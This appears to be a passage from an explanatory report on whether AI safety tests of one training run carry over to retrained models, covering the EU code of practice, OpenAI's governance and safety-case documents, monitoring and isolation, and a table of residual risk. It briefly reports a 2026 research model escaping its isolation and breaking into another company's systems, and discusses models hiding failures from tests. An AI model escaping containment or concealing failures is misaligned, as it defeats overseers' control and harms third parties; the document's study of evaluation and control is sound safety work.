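For rare behavior, the limit on odds is more useful than the limit on total variation distance. Suppose the best policy hides a failure in one answer out of 10,000, and ε equals β. The limit on total variation distance is 0.46, so it alone would allow the rate to rise to about 46%. But the odds of hiding a failure can grow by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, which keeps the rate below 7.4 in 10,000. If ε is 0.64 and β is 0.1, the factor is about 360,000, which is too large for the limit on odds to be useful either.

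### When does an updated model need new tests?

Safety rules that require new tests for every updated model rely only on claims about the particular checkpoint tested. If the rules let results carry over from an earlier model, they also assume that the two models are similar enough for those results to hold.

The European Union's voluntary code for providers of large AI models, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), allows some safety results for one model to carry over to a similar one. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must have independent outside evaluators test their models, unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that a model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. The comparison considers benchmark results and characteristics such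 as architecture. Companies usually have this information only for their own models, so the similarity exemption will mostly apply to successive models from one developer. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that signatories don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer".

Run-to-run variance is a problem for this comparison. The models from Feng and colleagues' six hardware configurations would look alike if compared only on architecture and puzzle-solving, but they differed greatly in how often they admitted failure, which an honesty benchmark would reveal. These models are far too small for the code to cover, but the example shows that a similarity test has to measure the traits that matter for safety in the new checkpoint itself.

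OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the code. OpenAI will update a model's safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a riskier use of the model and a serious incident. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if:

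- the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update;
- it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month; or
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

The first exception concerns a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies, and a retrained model could be equally capable but less honest. OpenAI might still have to update the report under its general rule, but only if it noticed the change. Releasing an updated model may also trigger what OpenAI calls light-touch evaluations, which it uses to decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report.

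OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold, and retraining could be one of them. It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a dangerous level of capability when it couldn't rule that out. Applying the same rule to training procedures would be very strict, because five runs without a bad result can't rule out that 45% of runs would be bad.

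Other companies also test at several stages. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that they typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Developers who make one for a single checkpoint need to revisit it after every retraining. They could instead make one for the training procedure, but they would then need evidence about the runs it could produce.

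OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) applies the idea to training. The company wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. An argument for continuing a run has to cover checkpoints that don't exist yet. Tests of the current checkpoint can support that argument, but the developers also have to argue that the next updates won't change the model too much, or that their safeguards will work even if the model does change that much.

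Two months later, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Before staff can use a model outside the isolated research environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily others can monitor it. Some tests check for specific failures, and others replay records of coding work to measure how the model tends to behave. After staff have used the model and before its public release, OpenAI reviews the monitoring alerts for changes in its behavior. These steps examine particular models, so they work even if another training run would have produced a different model.

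### Is it enough to test the released model?

The main argument for testing only the released checkpoint is that users never use the models from other runs. If a training recipe often fails but the developers recognize and discard the failures, the released model can still be safe. Testing one model thoroughly also costs far less than training 59 models.

The argument is weaker when tests miss some bad models, because the risk that remains after a pass depends on how often the procedure goes wrong. If p is the rate of bad runs and d is the share of bad models that the tests catch, and the tests never fail a good model, the chance that a model is bad despite passing is

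p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

| Share of bad models the tests catch | Chance a passing model is bad, if 5% of runs are bad | If 45% of runs are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.8% |

The same test result is therefore much more reassuring when it comes from a dependable procedure. Better tests make it less important to know how dependable the procedure is. If 45% of runs are bad, raising the share of bad runs caught, d, from 90% to 99% cuts the remaining risk by almost a factor of ten. Developing such tests may well cost less than repeating a large training run dozens of times. But developers can only estimate d for failures they know how to produce or recognize.

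Studying the training procedure matters more when a model is updated often. If 5% of runs are bad and a company retrains its model every month, the chance of at least one bad run in a year is 46%, so the tests have to work repeatedly. Researchers who recommend a training method also need evidence about the procedure, because other developers will run it and get different checkpoints.

Testing the released checkpoint also doesn't cover harm that happens before release. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model that the company didn't plan to release got around its isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Models in research may not have finished safety training, and during training they take many actions that no person checks individually. Repeating a whole frontier training run 59 times to measure this risk would also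 create 59 more opportunities for an accident.

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at the research stage, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. These safeguards can work even when developers can't accurately predict which behavior a training run will produce. But they still have to withstand whatever model the run produces, and OpenAI learned from the July breach that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models.
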